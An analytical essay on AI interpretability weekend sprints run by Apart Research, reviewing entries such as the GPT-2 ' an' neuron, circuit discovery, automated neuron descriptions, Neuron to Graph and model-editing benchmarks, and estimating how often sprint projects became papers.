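Many of these claims can be true at once. A weekend sprint can teach most participants a little and identify a few who deserve more help. It can identify them even if their findings are wrong, as long as the way a team works shows how able its members are. Supporters and sceptics can agree that most entries are preliminary but disagree about whether the few that go further justify the rest.

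Three questions divide the views:

1. Were the findings sound?
2. How often did anyone carry them further?
3. Did the sprint change its participants, or did it merely select people who were already on their way into research?

| View | Soundness | Follow-up | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints teach newcomers | Beginners make many mistakes but improve with feedback | People continue in research, perhaps on other projects | Changed: they gain skills or chances they would otherwise have lacked |
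| Sprints start papers | The main idea of the best entries survives further testing | Enough entries become papers to justify the cost | No firm prediction |
| Sprints filter talent | Findings may be wrong, but better researchers do visibly better work | Few teams continue, by design | Mostly selected: those chosen go on to do better than those turned away |
| Sprints yield unchecked results | Many findings fail when someone tests them | Few findings receive a proper check | Little changed, or they would have learned more elsewhere |

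A low rate of conversion from sprint projects to papers would count mainly against the claim that sprints are a good source of papers. It would not settle what sprints are worth, because both sceptics and people who see sprints as a filter expect a low rate. A high rate would support the claim only if the papers kept the weekend's idea and the idea held up. A team might instead publish something quite different after months of mentoring, in which case the sprint would have brought the team together but contributed little to the finding.

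Successful alumni are equally ambiguous evidence of a sprint's value. Showing that the weekend taught them something would require comparing them with similar people who did not attend. Even if it taught them nothing, the sprint could still have a counterfactual effect, meaning one that would not have happened without it. An engineer whom no fellowship would have noticed might get a research job because a judge liked their entry. If another programme would have accepted the same engineer a month later, the sprint made little difference.

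## What teams found in a weekend and what the judges faulted

About a third of the 49 entries to the first three interpretability weekends tried to explain something specific about one model, such as a neuron or a circuit. Fewer clearly proposed a new method, very few repeated published work or built a tool, and another third are hard to classify. The table sorts the entries by main output, based on the titles on Apart Research's page for the November event and the organisers' short summaries. The counts are approximate because some titles give little detail.

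| Main output | November 2022 | January 2023 | April 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A component, circuit or behaviour explained | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| A method or measure | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| A replication or test of published work | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A tool | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unclear | 5 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| All entries | 25 | 15 | 9 | 49 |

The explanations varied widely in ambition. In one, Kran and colleagues compared two transformers that performed the same task. They had compiled one from a written program, so they knew its mechanism, and the other had learned the task through training. Among the replications, Chris Mathwin searched a retrained copy of GPT-2 Small for a known circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence. Both tools were for plotting. One was the web app by Heimersheim and Ng, and the other showed how strongly a whole layer responded to each token.

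The table has no row for failed attempts because no team clearly presented its entry as one. Teams whose experiments failed had little reason to submit, though some teams reported partial failures. In *The Start of Investigating a 1-Layer SoLU Model*, for example, jakub151 described a behaviour that a toy model gets right and a few edge cases where it goes wrong.

Teams and judges could also disagree about whether a project had worked. In November, six people trained a network to play Connect Four, a game with a known perfect strategy. They reported that they could detect concepts from that strategy in the network's activations, and that this helped them play against the network. The entry won fourth prize, though Nanda, who liked the idea, thought the team hadn't made much progress.

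Ten reviewers ranked *Algorithmic bit-wise boolean task on a transformer*, by Mitelut, Scheurer and Petersson, last of the 24 rated entries for reproducibility, although its small logical task should have been among the easier things to reproduce. They ranked it seventh for interpretability.

### The " an" neuron

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo described their winning project in full in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, which LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* page dates to 11 February 2023, about three weeks after the sprint. They first had to find a sentence that would make a model predict " an". They gave up on GPT-2 Small and switched to GPT-2 Large, but it still ranked continuations such as "picked up" higher, so they began the prompt with a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree. The model then gave " an" a probability of 64% after "I climbed up the apple tree and picked".

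They then patched activations from the apple run into the lemon run, where the model predicts " a", and measured how much of the difference each patch restored. If *d* is the score for " an" minus the score for " a", the formula is:

share restored = (*d* after patching − *d* for lemon) / (*d* for apple − *d* for lemon)

Suppose *d* is 2 for the apple prompt and −2 for the lemon prompt. A patch that raises the lemon value to 0 restores half the difference.

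When Miller and Neo patched one layer at a time, attention in layer 26 seemed to bring in the information about "apple". The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 also stood out. Researchers already knew that GPT-2 depends on the layer 0 MLP for almost everything, so Miller and Neo concentrated on layer 31. Copying that whole MLP layer restored 49% of the difference.

They then patched the layer's neurons one by one, which is possible because neurons in the same MLP layer don't feed into one another. Neuron 892 alone restored 50%, slightly more than the whole layer, so the layer's other neurons didn't help on balance for this pair of prompts.

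Half the difference remained unexplained, although the logit lens had seemed to show that layer 31 produced nearly all of it. The authors suggested that a later layer might add support for " a" in the lemon run, which the patch would barely affect, but they did not know.

### What Nanda doubted and what the post added

Nanda was enthusiastic about Miller and Neo's weekend version, but he found only the patching results convincing. He considered the rest weaker evidence and "not very principled". One problem was that the team had described negating the neuron as ablation. Ablation changes an activation of 3 to 0, while negation changes it to −3. GPT-2's neurons never have strongly negative activations, so negation gives the rest of the network an input it doesn't normally receive, which could itself damage the prediction.

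The team had also compared the model's internal state with the neuron's input weights and found a close match. Nanda pointed out that this had to be true, because the neuron was strongly active and a close match makes a neuron active. He suggested instead looking at the neuron's activation on other text and calculating which tokens its output weights directly favour.

The post included both. Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text and found that it predicted " an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, so the pattern was not limited to text about fruit trees. At the highest activations, " an" was always the top prediction. The trend was somewhat noisy, suggesting that other parts of the model could also produce " an".

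The test measured the model's predictions, which differed a lot from the text. " An" occurred about 12,000 times in the text, but it was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. The neuron helps explain the model's use of the word, including how rarely the model predicts it.

For the output weights, Miller and Neo used a measure that they called congruence. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and it scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that list with the model's final internal state. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A neuron adds its output weights to the internal state, scaled by its activation, so its direct contribution to a token's score is roughly:

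activation × (output weights · token vector)

The part in brackets is the congruence. Neuron 892's congruence with " an" was far higher than with ordinary comparison tokens, and no other neuron's congruence with " an" came close. When the neuron is active, it adds something close to the vector for " an", which offers a simple mechanism for the patching result.

Miller and Neo then tried to find other neurons the same way, from weights alone. Their first candidate, a neuron for " though", also predicted " however". They tightened the search by requiring the neuron and token to be each other's best match. The top pair was a neuron in layer 33 and the token "i". In the five highest-scoring pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the prediction of its token.

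Five pairs from the top of a ranking are weak evidence about the thousands below them. The authors acknowledged this, and wrote that they did not know whether congruence measures how far a neuron predicts a token. A reader also objected that congruence depends on the scale of the output weights. In a network with a simpler activation function, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights would halve its congruence without changing what the network does. This rescaling isn't exact in GPT-2, but the authors accepted that a score that took the input weights into account might be better. The objection matters more for the search than for the result on neuron 892, whose effect they had measured directly by patching.

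The neuron promotes the token " an", which is usually the article. Another reader noticed that it can also start a longer word, such as "antagonist".

### The neuron in newer research

Three years later, *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) cited Miller and Neo's work as an example of research on individual neurons. The citation isn't a replication, but the paper includes a useful test of how far one can read a neuron's role from its weights.

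Many newer language models use gated neurons. A GPT-2 neuron calculates one number from its input and passes it through a fixed function. A gated neuron calculates two numbers, a gate value and an input value, passes the gate value through a function called Swish, and multiplies the results:

contribution = Swish(gate value) × input value × output weights

Either value can be negative, so the same neuron can raise a token's score in one sentence and lower it in another. A researcher can use congruence to identify the token, but not to predict whether the neuron will raise or lower the token's score.

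Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model, whose output weights closely match "again". Based on its input weights, they expected mostly positive activations, but 67.7% of its activations combined a positive gate with a negative input, which lowered the score of "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The neuron's increases in the score of "again" were easiest to interpret when both values were negative (17.34% of cases), as after "once" in "once again".

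They also summarised a broader objection from some researchers, who argue that a model stores its features as combinations of many neurons. Sparse autoencoders became popular for this reason, although recent studies have found that they don't always beat simpler methods. *GLUScope* treats single neurons as still worth studying because some features may correspond to just one. Neuron 892 is a good candidate for such a match, but it would be a mistake to expect most features to be as simple.

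### A circuit for gendered pronouns

Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer studied how GPT-2 Small continues a question like "Mary is clever, isn't" with " she", which requires several components to work together to match the pronoun to the name. They used ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a tool by Arthur Conmy that patches the connections between components and keeps those whose effect on the task exceeds a threshold. A low threshold leaves a large, cluttered circuit, but raising it may remove parts that matter.

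The team's circuit performed 65% as well as the full model while using 5% of the (head, position) pairs. Each pair is one attention head at one position in the sentence, because a head can do different things at different tokens. Nanda suspected the 5% was "a bit inflated" as an achievement, because most positions probably had nothing to do with the pronoun.

Suppose a team studies a 12-token sentence in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. That makes 1,728 pairs of a head and a token, and a circuit with 5% of them has about 86. If only three tokens matter, such as the name, the verb and the last token, only 432 pairs could be relevant, and the same circuit contains 20% of those. The team would have ruled out 80% of the plausible pairs, and most of the reduction from 1,728 pairs to 86 would come from ignoring words that no one expected to matter.

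Nanda offered this as a guess and wrote that he would love to be proven wrong. He was firmer in suggesting that the comparison prompt replace "Mary" with "John". Mathwin and Corlouer had used "That person", which removes the name as well as the gender, so the patches could pick out heads that only detect the presence of a name. With "John", those heads would have behaved the same way in both runs, and the heads that carry gender would have been easier to isolate.

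The team also found a smaller circuit that outperformed the full model, which can happen if the components left out were pushing towards the wrong pronoun. So a circuit can score well on their measure by doing the task well, even where it behaves differently from the model. To claim that a circuit explains the model's behaviour, a team would also need to show that the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model.

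Nanda was surprised that the name seemed to affect the word "is", which then affected where a later head attended from the end of "isn't". He wondered whether this reflected a grammatical circuit for recognising the form of the question. He also praised the team for showing how much the threshold changed the answer. The team later corrected a typo concerning their information-flow graphs. They had called their circuit preliminary in the title, and none of Nanda's criticisms contradicts that modest claim.

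### Describing neurons automatically

Finding one neuron by hand takes hours, and GPT-2 Large has more than 180,000 neurons. Two sprint teams therefore tried to have language models write descriptions of neurons, but both had trouble checking whether the descriptions were right.

In January 2023, Lo's *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons* started with the 20 texts that most strongly activated each neuron. Her program used FastText, which measures how similar words are in meaning, to keep neurons whose top tokens were related. It then substituted similar words and recorded whether the activation rose, which would suggest that the neuron responded to a meaning and not just to one word. Finally, GPT-3 described what the top tokens had in common, using a few words of context.

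The substitutions tested whether a neuron was worth describing, but not whether the description GPT-3 then wrote was accurate. Nanda's counterexample was neuron 134 in layer 6 of an eight-layer model. It responds to the "1" in "Page: 1" in one particular document format, but Lo's method had produced a much less specific description. Nanda also noted that the method mostly ignored the surrounding text, and that tokens are often fragments of words, for which synonyms make little sense. He suggested trying substitutions in the five tokens before the one that activates the neuron.

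Cunningham and Wagner built a more direct check into *AutoInterpret*, their April 2023 project, which they admitted starting slightly before the weekend. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo proposed a yes-or-no condition on the recent text, such as whether it mentions a country. The system checked the condition on many passages and calculated how well the results correlated with the neuron's activation in GPT-2 Large, then repeated the process to look for a better condition.

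This check can expose a description that sounds plausible but predicts nothing. It can also be too harsh, since a yes-or-no answer can't capture a neuron that responds weakly to some texts and strongly to others. One participant, very probably Cunningham or Wagner, built a ChatGPT-based neuron interpreter that weekend and found meaningful correlations for only one or two neurons in 50. The participant's main conclusion was that "which concept does this neuron correspond to?" was the wrong question, and that the field needed better theory before it could automate the work.

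Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) published a similar but much larger project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, on 9 May, about three weeks after the April event. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, one language model writes a short explanation of a neuron, and another uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on a text. The score depends on how well the predictions match the real activations. Predicting a graded activation is more demanding than answering yes or no, but both checks assume that a good description should let someone predict what the neuron will do.

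OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. The models and standards differed, so these figures can't be compared directly with one or two in 50, but a well-funded laboratory using GPT-4 had also found that most neurons are hard to describe briefly.

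Bills and colleagues noticed that their explanations tended to be too broad, which was also Nanda's complaint about Lo's. They had more ways than Lo to study the problem, including human scoring and ablation experiments. OpenAI still warned that even a high-scoring explanation might only describe a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar text. The explanations describe what activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the output. Miller and Neo had tested that effect, but only for one neuron.

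Later systems search more actively for counterexamples. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing explanations and tests them on prompts chosen to tell them apart. For example, a prompt with "1" in an ordinary sentence would have distinguished Nanda's explanation of neuron 134 from a general one about numbers.

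### Backup heads and soft prompts

Lucas Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil tested a known complication with ablation. Earlier research on GPT-2 Small had found heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence. When researchers ablated all of them, other heads copied the name instead. With backup heads like these, a component may look unimportant under ablation only because another has replaced it.

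The three wanted to know whether the backup heads were an artefact of one kind of ablation. They replaced the original heads' output with values from several distributions, and similar backup behaviour appeared each time. They also found another set of heads that backed up the backup heads. Nanda called this discovery "fascinating and unexpected", and his suggestions were about how to find out why it happens. For instance, he asked whether the backup heads respond to one direction in the ablated head's output.

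Nanda was less persuaded by a January entry on soft prompts, which are lists of numbers trained to make a model perform a task without a written instruction. A team of nine trained several soft prompts for the same task on GPT-2 and found that mixtures of them worked about as well as the originals. They concluded that the solutions form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two solutions is also a solution. Testing some mixtures can support this claim but can't prove it for every pair. Nanda wrote that he wasn't sure how compelling the specific results were, but he was impressed by how much the team had done and gave the entry one of the four prizes.

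### Two challenges with a known answer

Judges usually have no answer key. Stephen Casper provided something close to one in February 2023, when he published two trained networks but kept secret the rule he had used to label their training data. He wanted harder problems than interpretability researchers usually set themselves. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both networks at a sprint, most likely the one in April.

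The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) found that the network compared each picture with a particular image of a "1" and with that image's negative. It put pictures that strongly resembled either one in class 1 and all others in class 0. Their rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of pictures. Casper confirmed the solution.

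Heimersheim and Hobbhahn submitted an early version at the end of the weekend, and Heimersheim added most of the evidence about the mechanism later. They had identified 48 neurons that detect the "1", 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing. Setting the detectors to zero confusingly pushed almost every picture into class 1. The 31 neurons rest below zero when they detect nothing, so setting them to zero made them look partly active. This illustrates a weakness of setting neurons to zero, which Nanda considers less principled than using an average or random value.

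Heimersheim instead replaced each neuron's activation with its lowest value in the dataset. Removing the detectors for the negative this way reduced accuracy to chance on pictures resembling the negative, but barely affected accuracy on those resembling the "1". Removing the other group did the reverse. In a stricter test, he swapped each neuron's activation for one from another picture that was equivalent according to the explanation. Between 93% and 94% of the network's labels stayed the same, as expected if the explanation is nearly complete.

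The second network, a one-layer transformer, sorted pairs of numbers into two categories. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained in a follow-up post how the network assigned its labels, but they did not recover Casper's original rule. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover it from the network, which had never learned it. Casper (2023), in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, accepted this as a solution "with some reservations".

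Another researcher then analysed the same network in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* and gave a rather different account of the same process. The researcher at first suspected that the earlier solution was mostly wrong, and remained unsure whether parts of it were. Casper found both accounts impressive, but he still wanted to know why the network made mistakes only near the curved boundaries between its categories, which the new account didn't explain. So two careful teams could study a tiny network for weeks and still disagree about how it works, even though the person who trained it was there to respond.

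### Newer tools and coding agents

By November 2024, Goodfire's kit let sprint teams start from ready-made features instead of looking for meaningful neurons. One team in *Apart Hackathon* used these features to detect adversarial prompts. A detector is easier to test than an explanation because anyone can count its mistakes on new prompts. But a good score wouldn't prove that the features represent an attack. If the adversarial prompts were longer than the others or covered different subjects, the detector might be responding to those differences.

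Coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, change what a small team can attempt in two days. One person used an agent to test whether a program could break a soft prompt down into a weighted set of ordinary written prompts. The project ran for about 36 hours, less than the 44 hours allowed in the November 2022 sprint. The person was present for only a couple of those hours, and inefficient training code took up most of the rest. The agent produced a lot of work, much of which looked solid, but its user couldn't be confident in any of it and found it very hard to write up.

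Kirgis and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in a stricter trial, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and full research questions are harder than most sprint problems, but the results suggest that experts often object to something other than whether the code runs.

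With an agent, a sprint team could much more easily test a hundred prompts instead of two, or repeat an experiment on another model. Nanda had asked for this kind of extra work on the " an" neuron. But an agent that tries thousands of ideas overnight will also find more chance patterns, and a team that didn't follow the work may not know how many ideas the agent tried. Reviewers would have to spot these chance patterns in longer, better-written reports, with no more time to read them.

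### How often a flaw overturned a finding

Nanda commented on all eight prize-winning entries from November 2022 and January 2023, and none of his objections overturned a main finding. He identified specific flaws in four. Miller and Neo presented some weak evidence alongside strong evidence, and Mathwin and Corlouer's circuit was probably less compact than it sounded. Lo's descriptions were too general, and Alex Foote's method for simplifying the texts that activate a neuron made some changes that could not have any effect. These flaws narrowed each claim, though Lo's description of neuron 134 was of little use.

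He expressed general doubts about two more, the Connect Four network and the soft prompts, but did not name a decisive error in either. He mainly suggested further work for the remaining two, on backup heads and on the side effects of editing a model's facts.

This record is better than sceptics might expect, but the judges had picked these entries partly because they liked them. They also mostly read the reports without repeating the experiments, so they could easily have missed an error in the code or a result that held for only a few prompts. The 41 other entries from the first three events may well have had worse flaws.

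The projects that faced harder tests did less well as a group. Casper's first challenge ended in a clear success and his second in a partial one, while Cunningham and Wagner's check probably rejected most of the descriptions their own system produced. The better entries held up partly because their claims were modest. A finding about one neuron in one model is hard to overturn, but its narrowness also limits how much anyone can learn from it.

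## How many weekend projects became papers

Two of the four prize-winning entries from November 2022 became research papers within about six months. Alex Foote had worked alone on a way to shorten the texts that activate a neuron. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Hölscher had studied the side effects of editing a model's facts. Both projects kept their central idea, but they needed new co-authors and much more testing.

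### From shortened texts to Neuron to Graph

The texts that most strongly activate a neuron can be long, and it is hard to tell which words matter. Foote's program cut one such text down to the shortest piece that still produced a similar activation. It then used BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to replace each remaining word with likely alternatives, and measured the activation again. Some replacements kept the neuron active and others did not, which helped to show what the neuron responded to.

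One of Foote's examples was a neuron that responds to a snippet of document code referring to a figure. Five versions of the text that began with the same punctuation and the characters "bjc201" all gave an activation of 2.90. Four versions that began differently gave 0.05 or less.

Nanda loved the project but noticed that it included changes to words after the measured token. He called those changes "totally meaningless" because a GPT-style model reads from left to right. In the example, the five successful versions differ only after "bjc201" and have identical activations, probably because the neuron had already reached its peak by then.

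Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) fixed this in *N2G* by discarding the text after the token with the highest activation. Their program also discarded the text before that token, then put earlier tokens back one at a time until the activation reached at least half its original value. Suppose a neuron's activation on "software" is 4.0 in a long passage, 0.8 on the word alone, 1.0 in "for this software" and 2.6 in "licence for this software". The program stops after restoring "licence" because 2.6 is more than half of 4.0.

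Next, the program masked each remaining token to see how much the activation fell:

importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked / activation before masking)

If masking "licence" lowers the activation from 2.6 to 0.5, the word's importance is about 0.81, compared with 0.04 for "this" if masking it lowers the activation only to 2.5. The team kept tokens that scored above 0.75 and allowed any word in place of the others. They still used BERT to find substitutes, and combined the results into a graph showing which words activate the neuron and in which contexts.

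A graph can predict where a neuron will fire in new text, which Foote's lists of examples cannot do. For each neuron, the team built a graph from ten strongly activating texts and tested it on ten others. They measured precision (the share of predicted firings that happened), recall (the share of real firings that the graph predicted), and F1, which combines the two.

The April 2023 paper tested 50 neurons from each layer of a six-layer model. A month later, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested all 18,432 neurons, which took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. It also compared the graphs with two simple lists. One contained every token that had activated the neuron in the ten training texts, and the other contained those tokens together with the five tokens before them.

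| Layer | Graphs, April (50 neurons per layer) | Graphs, May (all neurons) | Token list | Phrase list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

*Average F1 scores. A perfect score is 1.*

The graphs beat both lists in every layer, but they did worse in later layers, where neurons tend to respond to more abstract patterns. In the last layer their average precision was 0.38, so most of the firings a typical graph predicted did not happen. In five of the six layers, the scores for all neurons were lower than for the April sample. The sample may have scored higher by chance, though the team had also switched to a smaller version of BERT.

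Both tests used only texts that strongly activate the neuron, so they don't measure how often a graph gives false alarms on ordinary text. The team also chose a type of model whose neurons are unusually easy to interpret, and expected the method to work less well on typical models.

Foote and colleagues also searched the graphs for any in which the same token appeared both as a trigger and as context, and found a neuron that seems to respond to any repeated sequence. They then compared all of the roughly 170 million pairs of neurons and found 60 with nearly matching graphs. One pair, from layers 1 and 4, had identical graphs. The team concluded that these two neurons behaved identically, but that is too strong, because graphs in layer 4 often predicted their neurons' behavior poorly.

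Foote's project became a workshop paper at ICLR 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. Apart Research described it in early 2024 as "a publication at ICLR 2023", but ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists it under the conference's workshops, which usually accept shorter and less finished work than the main programme. The index has no entry for the longer May version, which was probably only a preprint.

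Foote's method became part of a working tool, *DeepDecipher*, which lets people look up neurons in language models. *DeepDecipher* (2023) applies the method to all its models and thanks Foote for his help. But Apart counts both the tool and the method as products of its own fellowship, so this isn't evidence that outsiders adopted his work.

### From "loud facts" to a benchmark

Retraining a language model to correct one fact is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to edit the fact directly. One method, ROME, changes the weights of a single MLP layer. The sprint team used it to make a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and found that the edit also changed how the model completed sentences about other things. The edited model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The team called such edits "loud facts".

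ROME's creators had tested for side effects with a measure called specificity, which checks whether the model still answers correctly about similar subjects after an edit. The test questions missed the problem because they didn't mention the edited subject. The hackathon team proposed a harder measure, Specificity+, and predicted that it would detect loud facts unambiguously.

The team also found that ROME's edits did not carry over to simple logical consequences. After one edit, the model placed the Louvre in Rome but not in Italy. After another, it named Trump as Michelle Obama's spouse but did not name her as his. Nanda preferred the work on loud facts, which he considered a clever way to expose a gap in the existing measures. He added that ROME's creators had used better measures than most.

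*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) dropped the part about logic and turned Specificity+ into a benchmark. It started with CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. One edit changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, to English. After this edit, the model should still complete "The native language of Montesquieu is" with "French".

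The new version, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each test question, so the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is English comes just before the question about Montesquieu. The main score is the share of questions where the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the answer from the edit.

The team tested three editing methods. ROME changes one layer and MEMIT spreads the change over several. The third, a simple baseline, fine-tunes one layer and limits how much its weights can change. The table gives the scores for the two larger of the three models they used.

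| Model | Editing method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | None | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| | ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| | MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | None | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| | ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| | MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

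ROME and MEMIT looked almost harmless on the old test but did badly on the new one, so the weekend's finding held up across thousands of edits and three models. Contrary to the prediction, the measure was ambiguous, because the unedited models also did worse when the question followed a sentence containing the wrong answer. For GPT-J, that accounts for 20 of the 46 percentage points that ROME lost. The remaining 26 points are a better estimate of the damage from the edit. For fine-tuning, the figure is 5 points.

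The main score also misses some damage, since it compares only two possible answers. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 60%, "Rome" 10% and "Vatican" 1%. After an edit, the figures are 30%, 10% and 31%. The model still passes because "Paris" beats "Rome", although "Vatican" is now its top answer. The team therefore added a measure of how much the whole set of probabilities changes, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

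divergence = sum over all tokens of P × log(P / P\*)

Here P is a token's probability before the edit and P\* is its probability afterwards. In the Vatican example, the divergence is about 0.38.

For GPT-J, the divergence was about five times as high on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact with ROME, 11 times as high with MEMIT and 1.6 times as high with fine-tuning. The published values, around 0.00002 or less, look too low, because the average shift in the two answers' probabilities under ROME implies a divergence of at least 0.02. The team may have averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing over it, which would shrink every value for a model by the same factor and would not affect the comparison between methods.

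Fine-tuning had the best CounterFact+ result in eight of the nine combinations of model and measure. ROME and MEMIT work more reliably when someone rephrases the edited fact, so fine-tuning isn't the better editing method overall. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also noted that they had found the failures by inspecting examples by hand and had made only one edit at a time.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure specificity. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) examined 2,000 test questions from another popular dataset and found that an unedited Llama 3 model gave answers consistent with the dataset's for only about a third of them. If a model didn't know the right answer before the edit, a wrong answer afterward is not evidence of damage. The main score on CounterFact+ has the same weakness because it also relies on its dataset's answers.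 The divergence measure avoids this problem by comparing the edited model with the unedited one.

### What the teams added after the weekend

| | Shortened texts | Model editing |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint team | 1 person | 3 people |
| First paper | April 2023, about 5 months later | May 2023, about 6 months later |
| Authors | 5, then 6 on the longer version | 5 |
| Authors from the sprint team | 1 | 2 |
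| The judges' later role | Nanda and Kran became co-authors | Kran became a co-author, Nanda gave comments |
| Main additions | A graph that makes predictions, tests on every neuron, comparison with two simpler methods | A full benchmark, a second measure, MEMIT, two larger models |
| Where it appeared | Workshop at ICLR 2023 | Probably ACL 2023, a language-processing conference |

These are calendar months, and neither team recorded how many hours it worked. Both teams received mentoring and project management from Apart's fellowship, then called the Apart Lab. Two academics, Ioannis Konstas and Fazl Barez, joined both papers as co-authors.

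Nanda and Kran chose the November winners and then helped turn two of the winning entries into papers. Those papers are weak evidence that the judges could predict which projects would succeed, because the judges' own help may be why these two did.

It can also be hard to tell from a paper that it began at a sprint. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledged that they ran the first versions of their experiments at the hackathon, and they thanked Hölscher, the team member who did not become an author. But the acknowledgements in *Neuron to Graph* don't mention the event, although they thank Michelle Lo, who entered the January sprint. A search of acknowledgements alone would miss Foote's project.

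### Tracing the 49 entries

No other entry from the first three interpretability sprints has a known link to a paper. A few led to blog posts. LessWrong keeps a list of posts that came out of Alignment Jams but does not give the event for each one, so matching some posts to an event depends on dates and authors.

Miller and Neo's post about the " an" neuron clearly came from their January entry. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* and its follow-up very likely came from a single entry in April, since Heimersheim and Hobbhahn wrote in early May that they had worked on both challenges at "the last Alignment Jam". Edoardo Pona's *Superposition and Dropout*, also posted in May, matches the April event in date and subject. Heimersheim's tutorial on transformer interpretability appeared the day after the January sprint ended and may have grown out of the web app that Heimersheim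 and Ng had submitted.

| Known follow-up | November 2022 | January 2023 | April 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Post, clear link | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Post, probable or possible link | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| None known | 23 | 13 | 7 | 43 |
| All entries | 25 | 15 | 9 | 49 |

At least two of the 49 entries (4%) became papers, and between three and six led to a paper or a post. These counts are minimums, because a team could have published under another title without mentioning the weekend. "None known" in the table means that no paper, statement from Apart or entry in LessWrong's list connects the project to later work.

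Three of the eight prize-winning entries led to a paper or a post, compared with at most three of the other 41. The judges may have recognised the better ideas, but winners also got public praise, detailed comments and, in two cases, a judge as a co-author.

Few teams published, even though many seem to have been interested. The January event's submissions page on Alignment Jam marks five of the 15 entries "Yes", eight "Maybe" and two "No". These are most likely the teams' answers to the form's question about working towards publication. If so, 13 of the 15 teams were at least open to it, but none of their entries has a known paper. A team could express interest at the end of the weekend without committing to the months of unpaid work a paper would take.

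### Why Apart's totals don't give a conversion rate

In an early 2024 funding application, Apart Research counted 209 projects from 19 sprints since November 2022 and six papers by its fellows in 2023, a paper-to-project ratio of 2.9%. It also reported three accepted papers and five under review. The six may include preprints. The ratio is 1.4% with only the three accepted papers and would be 3.8% with all eight.

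By November 2025, Apart Research counted 485 reports and 22 peer-reviewed publications, a ratio of 4.5%. The count of 22 was probably out of date, because Apart Research had already given it in its fundraiser earlier that year, and the November account lists six papers accepted since June, one at the main NeurIPS conference and five at workshops. Adding those six gives 28 papers and a ratio of 5.8%.

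| Entries counted | Papers | Ratio | Did the papers come from those entries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 sprint: 25 | 2 | 8% | Yes |
| First three interpretability sprints: 49 | 2 | 4% | Yes |
| Sprint on multi-agent safety, 2023: 21 | 2 | 10% | Yes, according to Apart |
| All Apart sprints to early 2024: 209 | 6 | 2.9% | Not necessarily |
| All Apart sprints to November 2025: 485 | 22 | 4.5% | Not necessarily |

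The last two ratios aren't conversion rates, because Apart counted all its fellows' papers, wherever the ideas came from. A fellow may join someone else's project. For example, one participant in the METR weekend of March 2024 later contributed to a fellowship project and presented it at ICLR 2025. The METR weekend collected test tasks, so the paper may not have come from anything he submitted there. Of the six papers accepted after June 2025, Apart described only one as a follow-up to a hackathon project.

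A single entry can also lead to several papers. Foote's entry led to a workshop paper and a longer preprint, and it contributed to *DeepDecipher*. But Apart's count leaves out teams that published without its fellowship, which would make the true rate higher.

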